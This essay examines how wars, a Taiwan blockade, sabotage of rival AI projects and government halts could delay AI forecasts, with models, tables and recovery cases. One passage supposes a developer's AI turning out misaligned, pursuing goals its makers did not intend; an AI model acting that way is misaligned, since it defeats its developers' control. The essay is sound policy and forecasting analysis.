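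Some of the best-known AI forecasts of 2025 and 2026 come from the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. One milestone it forecasts is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, moved his median date for this milestone (the date by which he gives it even odds of arriving) from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*.

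Readers could not tell whether these forecast dates allowed for government intervention. The group's supporting documents implied that they did, but some of the forecasters were assuming the opposite, as Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted in August in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They decided that future forecasts would assume development as fast as is technically feasible.

That update still contains forecasts labelled "all-things-considered". Brendan Halstead, for instance, thought the group's model too confident and cut its 70 percent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60 percent, because the input data were rough and the model leaves out some technical obstacles. The assumption about speed still applied. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an AI better than a team of the best human researchers would probably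 arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". A blockade of Taiwan would not be a deliberate slowdown of AI, and it would change what is technically feasible, so neither assumption makes clear whether the forecast dates allow for a blockade.

Other forecasters say even less about disruption. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) compares two of them. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report* predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2027 without defining it. LEAP, a panel of experts and skilled forecasters, defined AGI as AI that outperforms the top tenth of experts at 90 percent of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost. The panel's median forecast in spring 2026 was 2050. Answers to an unconditional question should account for wars, but panellists may not consider them unless asked.

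*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, an essay written between mid-2025 and mid-2026, accepts that a model can leave out sudden shocks. But it criticizes forecasters for not saying when they do so, and wants them to estimate how likely the shocks are. It also notes that in the AI Futures Project's scenarios, China moves against Taiwan only because of AI, although it could do so for older reasons.

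### Ten conditions multiplied together

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), an entry in a contest run by the foundation Open Philanthropy, Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders include sudden shocks in their forecast and estimate a 0.4 percent chance of transformative AGI by 2043. They define transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks, including physical work, at human cost or less.

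They list ten conditions and give each a probability that assumes the earlier ones hold. Five are technical:

- Researchers find the algorithms (60 percent).
- AI learns new tasks faster than people do (40 percent).
- The running cost falls below $25 for an hour of human-equivalent work (16 percent).
- Cheap, capable robots become available (60 percent).
- Production of chips and power grows enormously (46 percent).

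The other five are derailments to avoid. A derailment is a shock that prevents a milestone within the forecast period rather than only delaying it.

| Source of derailment | Chance that it derails AGI | Chance of avoiding it |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | 30% | 70% |
| Delay caused by AI itself | 10% | 90% |
| War | 30% | 70% |
| Pandemic | 10% | 90% |
| Severe depression | 5% | 95% |
| All five together | 62% | 38% |

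The war figure multiplies a 40 percent chance of a severe war by 2042 by a 75 percent chance that such a war would push AGI past the deadline. For depressions, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders started from a chance of about 0.5 percent a year, or 10 percent over 20 years, and assumed that roughly half would do enough damage to cause the same delay.

The probabilities of the technical conditions multiply to 1.06 percent, and accounting for derailments such as wars, pandemics, depressions and regulation cuts that to 0.40 percent. The headline estimate would have been close to 1 percent even without the derailments.

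### Objections and replies

In an online discussion of the forecast, one critic asked what the 70 percent for war could mean, since a war makes AGI harder to build but not impossible. The authors replied that they had estimated the odds of a war delaying AGI beyond 2043. They thought most wars would not cause that long a delay, so they counted only the most severe.

Their derailments are therefore long delays judged against a single deadline, so the numbers depend on when AGI would otherwise have arrived. If AGI would have arrived between 2023 and 2043, with every year equally likely, and an early war delayed it by five years, only the quarter of arrivals due after 2038 would miss the deadline, far below the paper's 75 percent. If all the arrivals were due after 2038, every one would miss it. The authors made much the same point in their defence, saying they expected AGI to come near the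 end of the period, if at all.

Critics also suspected that multiplying separate odds for wars and depressions counts one chain of events several times, since the First World War contributed to the Depression, which contributed to the Second World War. The forecasters answered that the worst wars, pandemics and recessions of the past century looked fairly independent, and that they had estimated the odds of each assuming the others did not happen. Even if the five derailments overlapped completely, the chance of avoiding them all would be 70 percent instead of 38 percent, which would raise the forecast only to 0.74 percent.

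The authors conceded more on Taiwan. Their war estimate relied on the island's present share of chipmaking, but their fifth technical condition assumes that chip production will grow enormously, probably in many more places. They called this a great criticism and accepted that the current locations of production may have influenced them too much. Another critic argued that past financial crises caused no visible drop in papers, patents or the size of AI models, and thought that perhaps one crisis in ten would derail AGI.

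Another complaint was that the list contains only bad surprises. A war could start a government race to build AGI, an economic boom could bring much more money into the field, and an expensive early AGI could make scientific breakthroughs that make the next one cheaper. Giving each of these events a 5 percent chance of putting AGI back on course raises the forecast from 0.4 percent to about 14 percent, and even a 1 percent chance for each raises it to about 3 percent. Nobody had evidence for the 5 percent figures, but the authors agreed that including such events was reasonable and would make the forecast much higher.

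### The forecast after the progress of 2026

Progress since 2023 has undercut the probabilities given to several of the technical conditions. The 16 percent for running costs rests on an estimate that the brain does the equivalent of at least 10²⁰ operations a second, which would take some 50,000 H100 chips. AI agents already do long stretches of skilled software work on a tiny fraction of that many chips. Epoch AI data listed in 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* show global AI computing capacity doubling every seven months.

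The authors said their biggest disagreement with one critic was about how fast AI improves itself. They doubted that automating half the work at a company like OpenAI would change much, because researchers would then run short of chips. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues cited METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. How much of that speedup came from AI is disputed, but the speedup points towards the critic's view.

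Learning and robotics have advanced less. The paper's example of a skill that AI learns slowly was driving, because mistakes on real roads have serious consequences and simulators are imperfect. Driverless taxis now operate commercially in several American cities, but only after more than a decade of development, so both sides can cite the example.

As an illustration, if the 2026 evidence raised the probability for algorithms to 95 percent and for running costs and chip production to 80 percent each, with learning and robots unchanged, the five technical conditions would multiply to 14.6 percent. Keeping the old derailment odds would give a forecast of 5.5 percent, fourteen times the original. Derailments would then remove 9 percentage points instead of two-thirds of a point, so errors in their odds would matter much more than they did in 2023. Those odds should also be lower, since earlier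 arrival leaves more time to absorb a delay and less time for a war to break out first.

The 2023 paper was unusually pessimistic, but most forecasts erred in the same direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that nearly everyone had underestimated it, superforecasters most of all. Underestimating ordinary progress can add more error to a forecast than leaving out wars.

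### Shifting the forecast by a delay

Treating a shock as a delay requires three inputs: the baseline forecast without the shock, the chance of the shock, and the delay it would cause. Let F(t) be the baseline chance that the milestone arrives by time t, p the chance of a shock early in the period, and D the delay. The adjusted chance is

$$P(t) = (1-p)\,F(t) + p\,\mathrm{E}\bigl[F(t-D)\bigr]$$

where E stands for the average over all the delays the shock might cause. With no shock, the baseline applies. With a shock that costs a year, the chance of arrival by year 4 is whatever the baseline gave for year 3.

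Suppose the baseline rises by 12 percentage points a year, reaching 38 percent by year 3 and 50 percent by year 4, and there is a 20 percent chance of a shock that causes a one-year delay.

$$0.8 \times 50\% + 0.2 \times 38\% = 47.6\%$$

Treating the same shock as a derailment replaces the 38 percent with zero and gives a forecast of 40 percent. The delay lowers the forecast by 2.4 points, and the derailment lowers it by 10. If the baseline keeps rising at the same rate, the delay moves the median from year 4 to about two and a half months later, and the derailment moves it by about a year.

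The shock may come late in the four years, in some cases after AI has already reached the milestone. If it is equally likely to happen at any time in the period, the result is 47.9 percent instead of 47.6, so the simpler formula is good enough here.

A forecaster could draw the length of the delay from past recovery times, such as the illustrative skewed curve from earlier, which has a median of six months and a mean of about a year. Averaging over that curve gives 47.9 percent. Assuming that every shock causes exactly the median delay of six months gives 48.8 percent, which understates the damage by almost half because a few very long delays cause much of it. The forecaster would also need to convert recovery times for a single site into a delay for the whole field.

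The same delay changes the chance of arrival by some dates much more than by others. If most of the probability falls in 2027, as in Lifland and colleagues' November forecast, a one-year delay would greatly reduce the chance of arrival by the end of 2027 but barely change the chance by 2032. Similarly, if AGI would probably have arrived by 2035, a war that delays it by three years would barely change the chance of arrival by the 2043 deadline.

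### Shocks that the trend already contains

Many forecasters get their baseline by extending a trend from a period that had its own shocks. METR's data on the length of tasks that AI can complete begin in 2019, so they cover the Covid-19 pandemic, the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022, the Texas storm and the Naka fire. If those events slowed AI progress, the trend already reflects the slowdown, and lowering the forecast to allow for another such shortage counts the same kind of event twice.

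Counting shocks twice usually has a small effect on a forecast. Suppose ordinary shocks set AI back three months between 2019 and 2025, and the trend over those six years shows a doubling every seven months. Without the shocks, the doubling time would have been about 6.7 months. The seven-month trend already includes the shocks, so a forecaster who subtracts another three months of progress every six years slows the forecast by an unnecessary 4 percent.

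However, a short record is a poor guide to rare events. A shock that happens on average once every five years has about a 74 percent chance of appearing in six years of data, but one that happens every fifty years has only an 11 percent chance. A war over Taiwan or an earthquake that closes several advanced fabs for months is the rarer kind, so a forecaster should add it to the forecast separately.

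Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with strong records in prediction contests, counts four large pandemics in the past hundred years, including Covid-19. A trend from 2019 to 2025 contains one in six years, several times the usual rate. A forecast that extends this trend arguably allows too much delay for future pandemics, unless the next one is much worse than Covid-19.

Trends also include good luck. The surge of investment that followed ChatGPT's release in late 2022 may not happen again, so a trend that includes it could be too fast, just as a trend with unusually many disasters could be too slow.

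### How likely the large shocks are

In October 2024, seven members of Samotsvety estimated the chance that each of several disasters would kill more than a million people in a single year within the next decade. The essay on Taiwan quotes prices from Manifold, an online prediction market that has forecasts of a war over the island.

| Forecast | Event | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety, October 2024 | War that kills over a million people in a year, within ten years | 23% |
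| Samotsvety, October 2024 | World war on that scale, within ten years | 12% |
| Samotsvety, October 2024 | Natural pandemic on that scale, within ten years | 22% |
| Samotsvety, October 2024 | Financial crisis on that scale, within ten years | 0.6% |
| Manifold, between mid-2025 and mid-2026 | China invades Taiwan by the end of 2027 | 22% |
| Manifold, between mid-2025 and mid-2026 | China invades Taiwan before 2030 | 37% |
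| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, June 2023 | Severe war by 2042, if AGI is otherwise on course | 40% |

Samotsvety's summary gives 23 percent for war and 12 percent for a world war, but its detailed discussion gives 25 and 15 percent. Either way, its war estimate is close to Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' when both are expressed per year, at roughly 2.5 percent.

Deaths are a poor measure of damage to AI development. A blockade of Taiwan could stop most advanced chip production while killing few people, and a deadly civil war far from any chip factory might hardly affect production. The financial-crisis figure is so low because financial crises seldom kill that many people. One Samotsvety member put the chance of a crisis, regardless of deaths, at 15 percent, which is more relevant to investment in AI.

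Forecasts of conflict over Taiwan vary widely. One member of Samotsvety gave a 15 percent chance of a conflict within ten years and a 40 percent chance that such a conflict would kill over a million people in a year, for a combined chance of 6 percent. Another put the chance of a war on that scale at 20 percent. A third thought a war between the United States and China more likely than not within the decade, while the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance at 10 percent by 2035. Manifold's prices imply even higher odds per year, even though the essay's author believes they leave out blockades. The author thought 22 percent for an invasion by the end of 2027 might be a bit high and had bet accordingly.

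A 15 percent chance over ten years is about 1.6 percent a year, and 37 percent over about four years is 11 percent a year. The length of the delay is just as uncertain. The essay cites one estimate that other chipmakers would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and another that world production of microprocessors could fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. The next table applies both annual rates and both delays to the earlier example, where the baseline is 50 percent by year 4. It treats a 15-year collapse as a derailment.

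| Chance of war over Taiwan | War costs 20 months | War derails AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6% a year (6% in four years) | 48.7% | 46.9% |
| 11% a year (37% in four years) | 42.6% | 31.5% |

These results assume that the war comes early, so they somewhat overstate its effect. At the lower odds of war, even a complete collapse lowers the forecast by only about 3 points, so a forecaster could reasonably leave Taiwan out of a four-year forecast. At the higher odds, the length of the delay is the more important number to get right.

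### Shocks that arrive together or come from AI

A war over Taiwan would probably also bring a financial crisis and emergency controls on chips. The formula handles such linked shocks better than multiplying separate derailment probabilities does. Suppose two shocks each have a 20 percent chance of happening and each cause a one-year delay. If they are independent, the forecast by year 4 falls to 45.2 percent. It falls to the same figure if they always strike together and their delays add up, because the baseline in the example rises in a straight line. If they strike together but their delays overlap, so that developers wait for new chips and for permission to use them in the same year, the forecast is 47.6 percent, as with a single shock.

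With derailments, the chance of arrival by year 4 depends much more on how the two shocks are related. It is 32 percent if they are independent and 40 percent if they always occur together.

Some shocks may speed AI up. One of the paper's critics saw about a 20 percent chance that an invasion of Taiwan would make AGI by 2043 more likely, and a higher chance if the war began before 2030. A speed-up can be entered in the formula as a negative delay. If a fifth of the shocks in the example bring the milestone forward a year and the rest set it back a year, the forecast is 48.6 percent instead of 47.6. Germany's aircraft industry grew under bombing partly because it had idle factories, but AI developers had almost no spare chips in 2026, so a similar surge would have to come from money or government priority.

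AI progress can itself cause a shock, so the baseline and the chance of a shock depend on each other. Suppose the shock has a 30 percent chance in scenarios where AI would otherwise reach the milestone by year 4 and a 10 percent chance in the rest, which still averages 20 percent. The possibility of a one-year delay then lowers the probability of reaching the milestone by year 4 by 3.6 percentage points instead of 2.4, because the shock is more likely in the scenarios where it can push arrival past year 4.

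The order of events also matters, because only a war that starts before superintelligence arrives can delay it. One Samotsvety member gave superintelligence a 40 percent chance of arriving within ten years, and put the chance of a war killing over a million people in a year at about 60 percent if it did and 25 percent if it did not. Together these make a 39 percent chance of war, which is too high to use as p because it includes wars caused by superintelligence's arrival. Only earlier wars should count, including any that a rival starts to stop the technology from being built.

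## Scenarios in which AI development is halted from outside

An externally imposed pause is a halt to AI development that the developers did not choose. A war, a disaster, a loss of supply or a government order could cause one. Its length would depend on what had stopped and who could restart it.

### Slowing software by slowing chips

The idea of slowing AI through the factories that make its chips is older than today's AI companies. Gwern Branwen's essay *Slowing Moore's Law*, first published in 2012, is about brain emulation, the simulation of a whole human brain on a computer. Emulation would need enormous computing power, so chips would have to keep getting cheaper, as they had for decades under Moore's law. Cheap chips come from a small number of very expensive factories. Branwen thought that governments could shut these factories down but terrorists could not, and that governments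 could therefore delay brain emulation by regulating chip factories worldwide.

Chipmaking has become more concentrated since then. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints, reports that Taiwan makes 92 percent of leading-edge logic chips (processors). One firm sells about 86 percent of AI processors, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory used alongside them.

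Other changes have weakened Branwen's argument. The compute used to train leading models has doubled about every six months, far faster than chips improve, because developers also buy many more chips each year. If chip technology froze at its 2026 level, AI progress would slow but continue for as long as factories kept shipping chips. Governments also have less control over existing algorithms and chips. *The Closing Window* (2026), on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, rates progress in algorithms as almost impossible to reverse and finds new chips considerably easier to track than chips already sold.

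### A blockade of Taiwan, or a war over it

China might act if it thought Taiwan was about to declare formal independence. Bloomberg Economics (2026) considers both an invasion and a total blockade unlikely for now. In July 2026 the US senator Tammy Duckworth warned that in 2028 China might prefer an economic blockade, presented as a maritime safety measure, to an invasion (Focus Taiwan, *Duckworth warns China may opt for economic blockade of Taiwan in 2028*, 2026). China could also call the operation a quarantine and claim to be enforcing its own customs law. Unlike a blockade, a quarantine is not an act of war under international law, so other governments would find it harder to agree on a response.

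Estimates vary of how much advanced chip production the world would lose without Taiwan. Bloomberg Economics puts Taiwan's share of the most advanced processors at 62 percent, while Mickle, in *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored*, puts it at 90 percent. They probably define "advanced" differently. The higher figure is the better guide for AI, because DW's *Taiwan's AI surge fuels global power, amid growing risks* (2026) attributes more than 90 percent of the most advanced chips used in AI to TSMC, which makes nearly all of them in Taiwan.

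A blockade of Taiwan would stop exports at once and production somewhat later. *Lights Out?*, by Cancian and Heginbotham, describes 26 war games of a blockade run for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Taiwan imports most of its fuel. If no ships got through, its coal would run out in the ninth week and electricity would fall to 20 percent of normal, according to CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025). At that level all manufacturing stops, including chipmaking (Defense News' *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan's electricity, war game warns* (2025)). TSMC alone used about 8 percent of Taiwan's electricity in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026). Keeping its fabs running would therefore take about two-fifths of the remaining electricity, which hospitals and water pumps would also need.

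Ships got through in some of the games. In one, American and Taiwanese convoys restored full power within the 20 simulated weeks, after it had fallen to 35 percent, but lost more than a hundred merchant ships. In all five games where the players could choose how far to escalate, the navies fired on each other.

War would do more damage. Bloomberg Economics notes that many military targets are close to chip factories, that cyberattacks could cut off the factories' utilities, and that engineers might refuse to work during a siege. Capturing the factories would not restart them, because they need a constant supply of spare parts, gases, chemicals and software from abroad (Fortune, 2023).

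AI chips already in data centres would keep running, as would fabs outside Taiwan. TSMC's first fab in Arizona is increasing its output of 4-nanometre chips, the generation many AI processors use. Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* that the second fab would start receiving tools in the last quarter of 2026 and the third in September 2027. Deutscher (2026) reported in *TSMC to invest $100B more in US chip infrastructure* that TSMC broke ground on a fifth fab on 4 December 2026, on a site due to have 12.

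The Arizona fabs still depend on Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins a finished AI processor to its memory. When Mickle's article appeared in February 2026, Nvidia's Arizona-made chips had to be sent to Taiwan for this step. TSMC began early construction of its first American packaging plant only that April, according to Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026).

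Packaging may limit the supply of AI chips more than processor production does. Epoch AI found that the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90 percent of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12 percent of advanced processor production. Factories outside Taiwan could in principle make many of the processors AI needs if they dropped their phone and laptop customers. Designers would first have to adapt their chips to those factories, and there would still be too few places to package the chips.

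Existing chip stocks would soften the impact in the first months. Bloomberg Economics expects chip inventories to run out within weeks, but a confidential 2022 industry report obtained by Mickle found that many of the largest American technology companies could operate for several months. AI developers also have chips they have bought but not yet installed.

A blockade could end if convoys broke it, China lifted it, or the parties reached a settlement. CSIS suggested small concessions that would let Beijing declare victory, such as international observers in Taiwan's customs houses. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* raises the possibility that Washington would give China better access to advanced chips as part of the deal. Bloomberg Economics models both a blockade and a war as lasting a year for simplicity, but it expects a blockade to end much sooner and thinks a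 war could plausibly last a few months.

The recovery after that would depend on the state of the fabs.

| State of the fabs when the halt ends | Closest case | Time it took |
|---|---|---|
| Clean rooms maintained, tools intact | UMC, 1999 | 10 days to full production |
| Power lost for days, tools intact | Samsung Austin, 2021 | About 5 weeks to near-normal production |
| Some tools and power supply damaged | Renesas Naka, 2011 | 82 days to restart, over 6 months to normal supply (forecast) |
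| Buildings usable, all tools lost | TSMC's second Arizona fab | 7 to 14 months from first tools to volume production (planned) |
| Fabs destroyed | TSMC's first Arizona fab | About 4 years from announcement to production |

The Arizona dates come from peacetime. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) gives the second half of 2027 as the target for the second fab, but tools would take longer to arrive after a war. The other cases may also make recovery look faster than it would be, because none of those fabs had stood without power for months.

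If a blockade lasted 20 weeks and the fabs then took as long to restart as Naka did in 2011, new supply would be missing for about seven and a half months. If installed compute normally doubles every ten months and 90 percent of new chips come from Taiwan, the field would fall six to seven months behind its planned compute. Chips finished before the power failed could ship as soon as the blockade lifted, which would shorten the delay a little. If the loss instead lasted the 20 months that TSMC's rivals might need to catch up, the field would be about 16 months behind. Losing the Arizona chips as well, for lack of packaging, would raise the two delays to seven and a half and 20 months.

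### A strike on a rival's AI project

One government might sabotage another's AI projects if it believed the other was close to superintelligence, AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that any great power would sabotage a rival's project rather than let it gain such an advantage, which gives governments a reason not to race. The paper calls this deterrent Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Physical attack would be the last resort, after covert sabotage and cyberattacks. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, adds that states would probably make such threats anyway, and that the task is to make the situation stable.

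Some policy analysts now openly discuss attacking data centres. In September 2026, Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, reported on a study by Jacob Stokes that urges Washington to prepare military options against Chinese data centres. Stokes also called strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war, according to the French-language article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*. Iran's Revolutionary Guards have already threatened a large AI site. Epoch AI noted that during the war in the Gulf they threatened to destroy Stargate UAE, a gigawatt-scale data centre under construction for OpenAI.

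A strike on a data centre would stop the work at that site. The project's other data centres would keep running, and its researchers, code and any copies of its models stored elsewhere would survive. Competitors in other countries would carry on unless they were attacked too.

Critics doubt that a comparison with nuclear weapons holds, because nuclear deterrence threatens a country's survival, while a company can replace a data centre. Past attacks support their view that the damage would be temporary. Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz had as many working centrifuges as before within two years of the Stuxnet sabotage, and American agencies estimated that the 2025 strikes delayed Iran's nuclear program by months.

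Supporters can answer that the damage doesn't have to be permanent. Suppose a project is six months ahead of its rival in compute and loses a campus that holds half of its chips. If compute doubles every ten months, the project falls ten months behind its own plan and four months behind the rival. A government that expects this has little to gain from a lead. But the project's algorithms would survive, so its capability would at first fall by less than its compute. If the victim retaliated in kind, both would fall back and neither would gain.

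Keeping a project halted would take repeated strikes, as it did at Germany's Leuna fuel plant, and therefore a continuing war. The target would also adapt. Iran moved work into a mountain after the 2020 sabotage, and Iraq started a larger, secret program after Israel bombed its reactor. An AI project that hid or scattered its chips would be harder to strike again and to monitor.

According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), deterrence by sabotage is stable only if both sides can see enough of each other's AI projects and are capable enough of sabotaging them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, and a government would have to choose between open war and doing nothing.

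The halt could end when the victim rebuilt, when the two governments agreed on limits, or when one of them stopped believing the threat. AWS's data centres in the Gulf were still not fully repaired after nine months, but AWS was not racing a rival. A state that put its best engineers and its own money into rebuilding might be faster, provided it could get the chips. The length of a halt is least certain when a threat works without an attack. A government that quietly kept its project small would leave no damage and no clear start date, so the historical record contains almost no comparable cases.

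### A government halt after a disaster

No government has yet stopped AI development because of an accident. Such a halt would follow an event that killed many people or did great economic damage and that the public, rightly or wrongly, blamed on AI. The event might be a cyberattack by autonomous agents or an epidemic of an AI-designed pathogen.

The wording of the order would determine what stopped. A ban on training larger models would leave existing ones on sale, while a ban on running advanced models would also cut off developers' income and anger customers who depend on those models. Either order would be easiest to enforce inside one country. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that watching data centres may be enough for domestic rules, but that secret data centres and training spread over many sites would be a problem for agreements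 between states that distrust each other. It recommends tracking AI chips from the factories that make them, of which there are fewer than 20.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes a possible worldwide halt. Countries would allow chipmaking to continue, but inspectors would track memory, processors, packaging and server assembly. The rules would be stricter for chipmaking equipment than for chips, because a chip typically lasts only a few years, while a factory can turn out new ones for many years after its owner leaves the agreement. The proposal is close to Branwen's plan, but it has a weakness he could not have known about. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that such controls work only while a few companies make the chips, and China is building its own industry.

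Installed chips would outlast all but a very long ban on new ones. About two-thirds of the chips running at the end of 2025 were less than a year old. All of those would still be working four years into a ban that began then if chips last five years, or two years into it if they last three. Owners who could not buy replacements would probably also keep old chips running longer than they do now.

A halt imposed from outside ends when officials give permission, which has taken from days to years in past cases. Falcon 9 flew again 15 days after it was grounded in July 2024. Biologists who paused some DNA experiments in 1974 resumed them after about a year. Among undamaged nuclear reactors, Sendai 1 took 53 months to restart, the one at Three Mile Island took six and a half years, and some in Japan were still shut after 15 years.

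A halt to AI development would not closely resemble the short cases. Regulators cleared Falcon 9 because they could identify what had gone wrong and check that SpaceX had fixed it. No agreed test shows that an advanced AI model is safe, so officials would have to write one first. After the Fukushima disaster, Japan's new nuclear rules took more than two years to come into force. A developer whose own system had caused the disaster would face the same doubts as TEPCO, and its competitors might get permission much sooner.

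Governments would also face strong pressure to lift the order. A government that relied on AI for its economy or army, and saw a rival carrying on, would resemble the Soviet Union after Chernobyl, which needed the electricity, more than Japan, which could import fuel. A halt in only some countries would probably be shorter than the reactor cases suggest, while a halt that the main AI powers had agreed on could last as long as the agreement.

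### Would an unplanned pause make AI safer?

People who expect a halt to help point out that researchers don't yet know how to control systems much more capable than people, and that laws, inspectors and treaties take years to set up. On this view, any delay gives researchers and governments more time, and its cause matters little.

Others think the cause of the halt matters a great deal. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that in a war, governments that had come to see AI as decisive might attack fabs and data centres and run secret state projects with little room for safety research. It also acknowledges that sabotage on both sides could delay AGI significantly. A commenter in the online discussion *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* argues that a developer with a comfortable lead can slow down if its AI turns out to be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals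 its makers did not intend. The commenter adds that neither side would have such a lead if China cut off Taiwan and brought American compute down to its own level. Another worry is that development would speed up after the halt, though the search for this effect, known as overhang, in other technologies found only one partial match.

Past recoveries are relevant to several assumptions in this argument, but they can't settle how useful an extra year of safety research would be.

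During a chip shortage, AI would continue to advance, though more slowly than planned, because developers would keep running their installed chips and using them to improve algorithms. Safety researchers would still have current models to study, but they would compete for chips with paying customers and with the experiments that make models stronger. A developer in financial trouble might well cut safety research early, since it brings in no revenue. Safety work that needs little compute, such as theory or drafting rules, would gain the most from the slowdown.

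People and methods also survive a halt. When it ends, researchers still have whatever they learned about safety in the meantime, as well as what they already knew about building powerful systems. But a long halt, such as a ten-year ban, could scatter AI researchers, including those who work on safety, as the long lull in orders scattered reactor builders.

The fear that a halt would drive development into secrecy has the clearest support in the historical record, at least for attacks, because Iraq and Iran responded that way. Their weapons programs resemble a state AI project more than a commercial one, but a state would probably also take control of a company whose data centres had become military targets.

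Halts that need permission to end have a better record of improving safety. NASA used both of the shuttle's long groundings for redesign, and Japan's nuclear regulator could refuse to let a reactor restart until its operator had done the required safety work. Nobody has that power in a blockade, so once shipping resumes, developers can install every chip they receive, whether or not anyone has used the time to make the next model safer.

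Even so, the reactor operators knew they were protecting against a larger earthquake or a higher wave. An order issued in the weeks after an AI disaster would have to say which experiments could continue for safety, and many of those, such as training a model to follow instructions more reliably, also make the model more useful.
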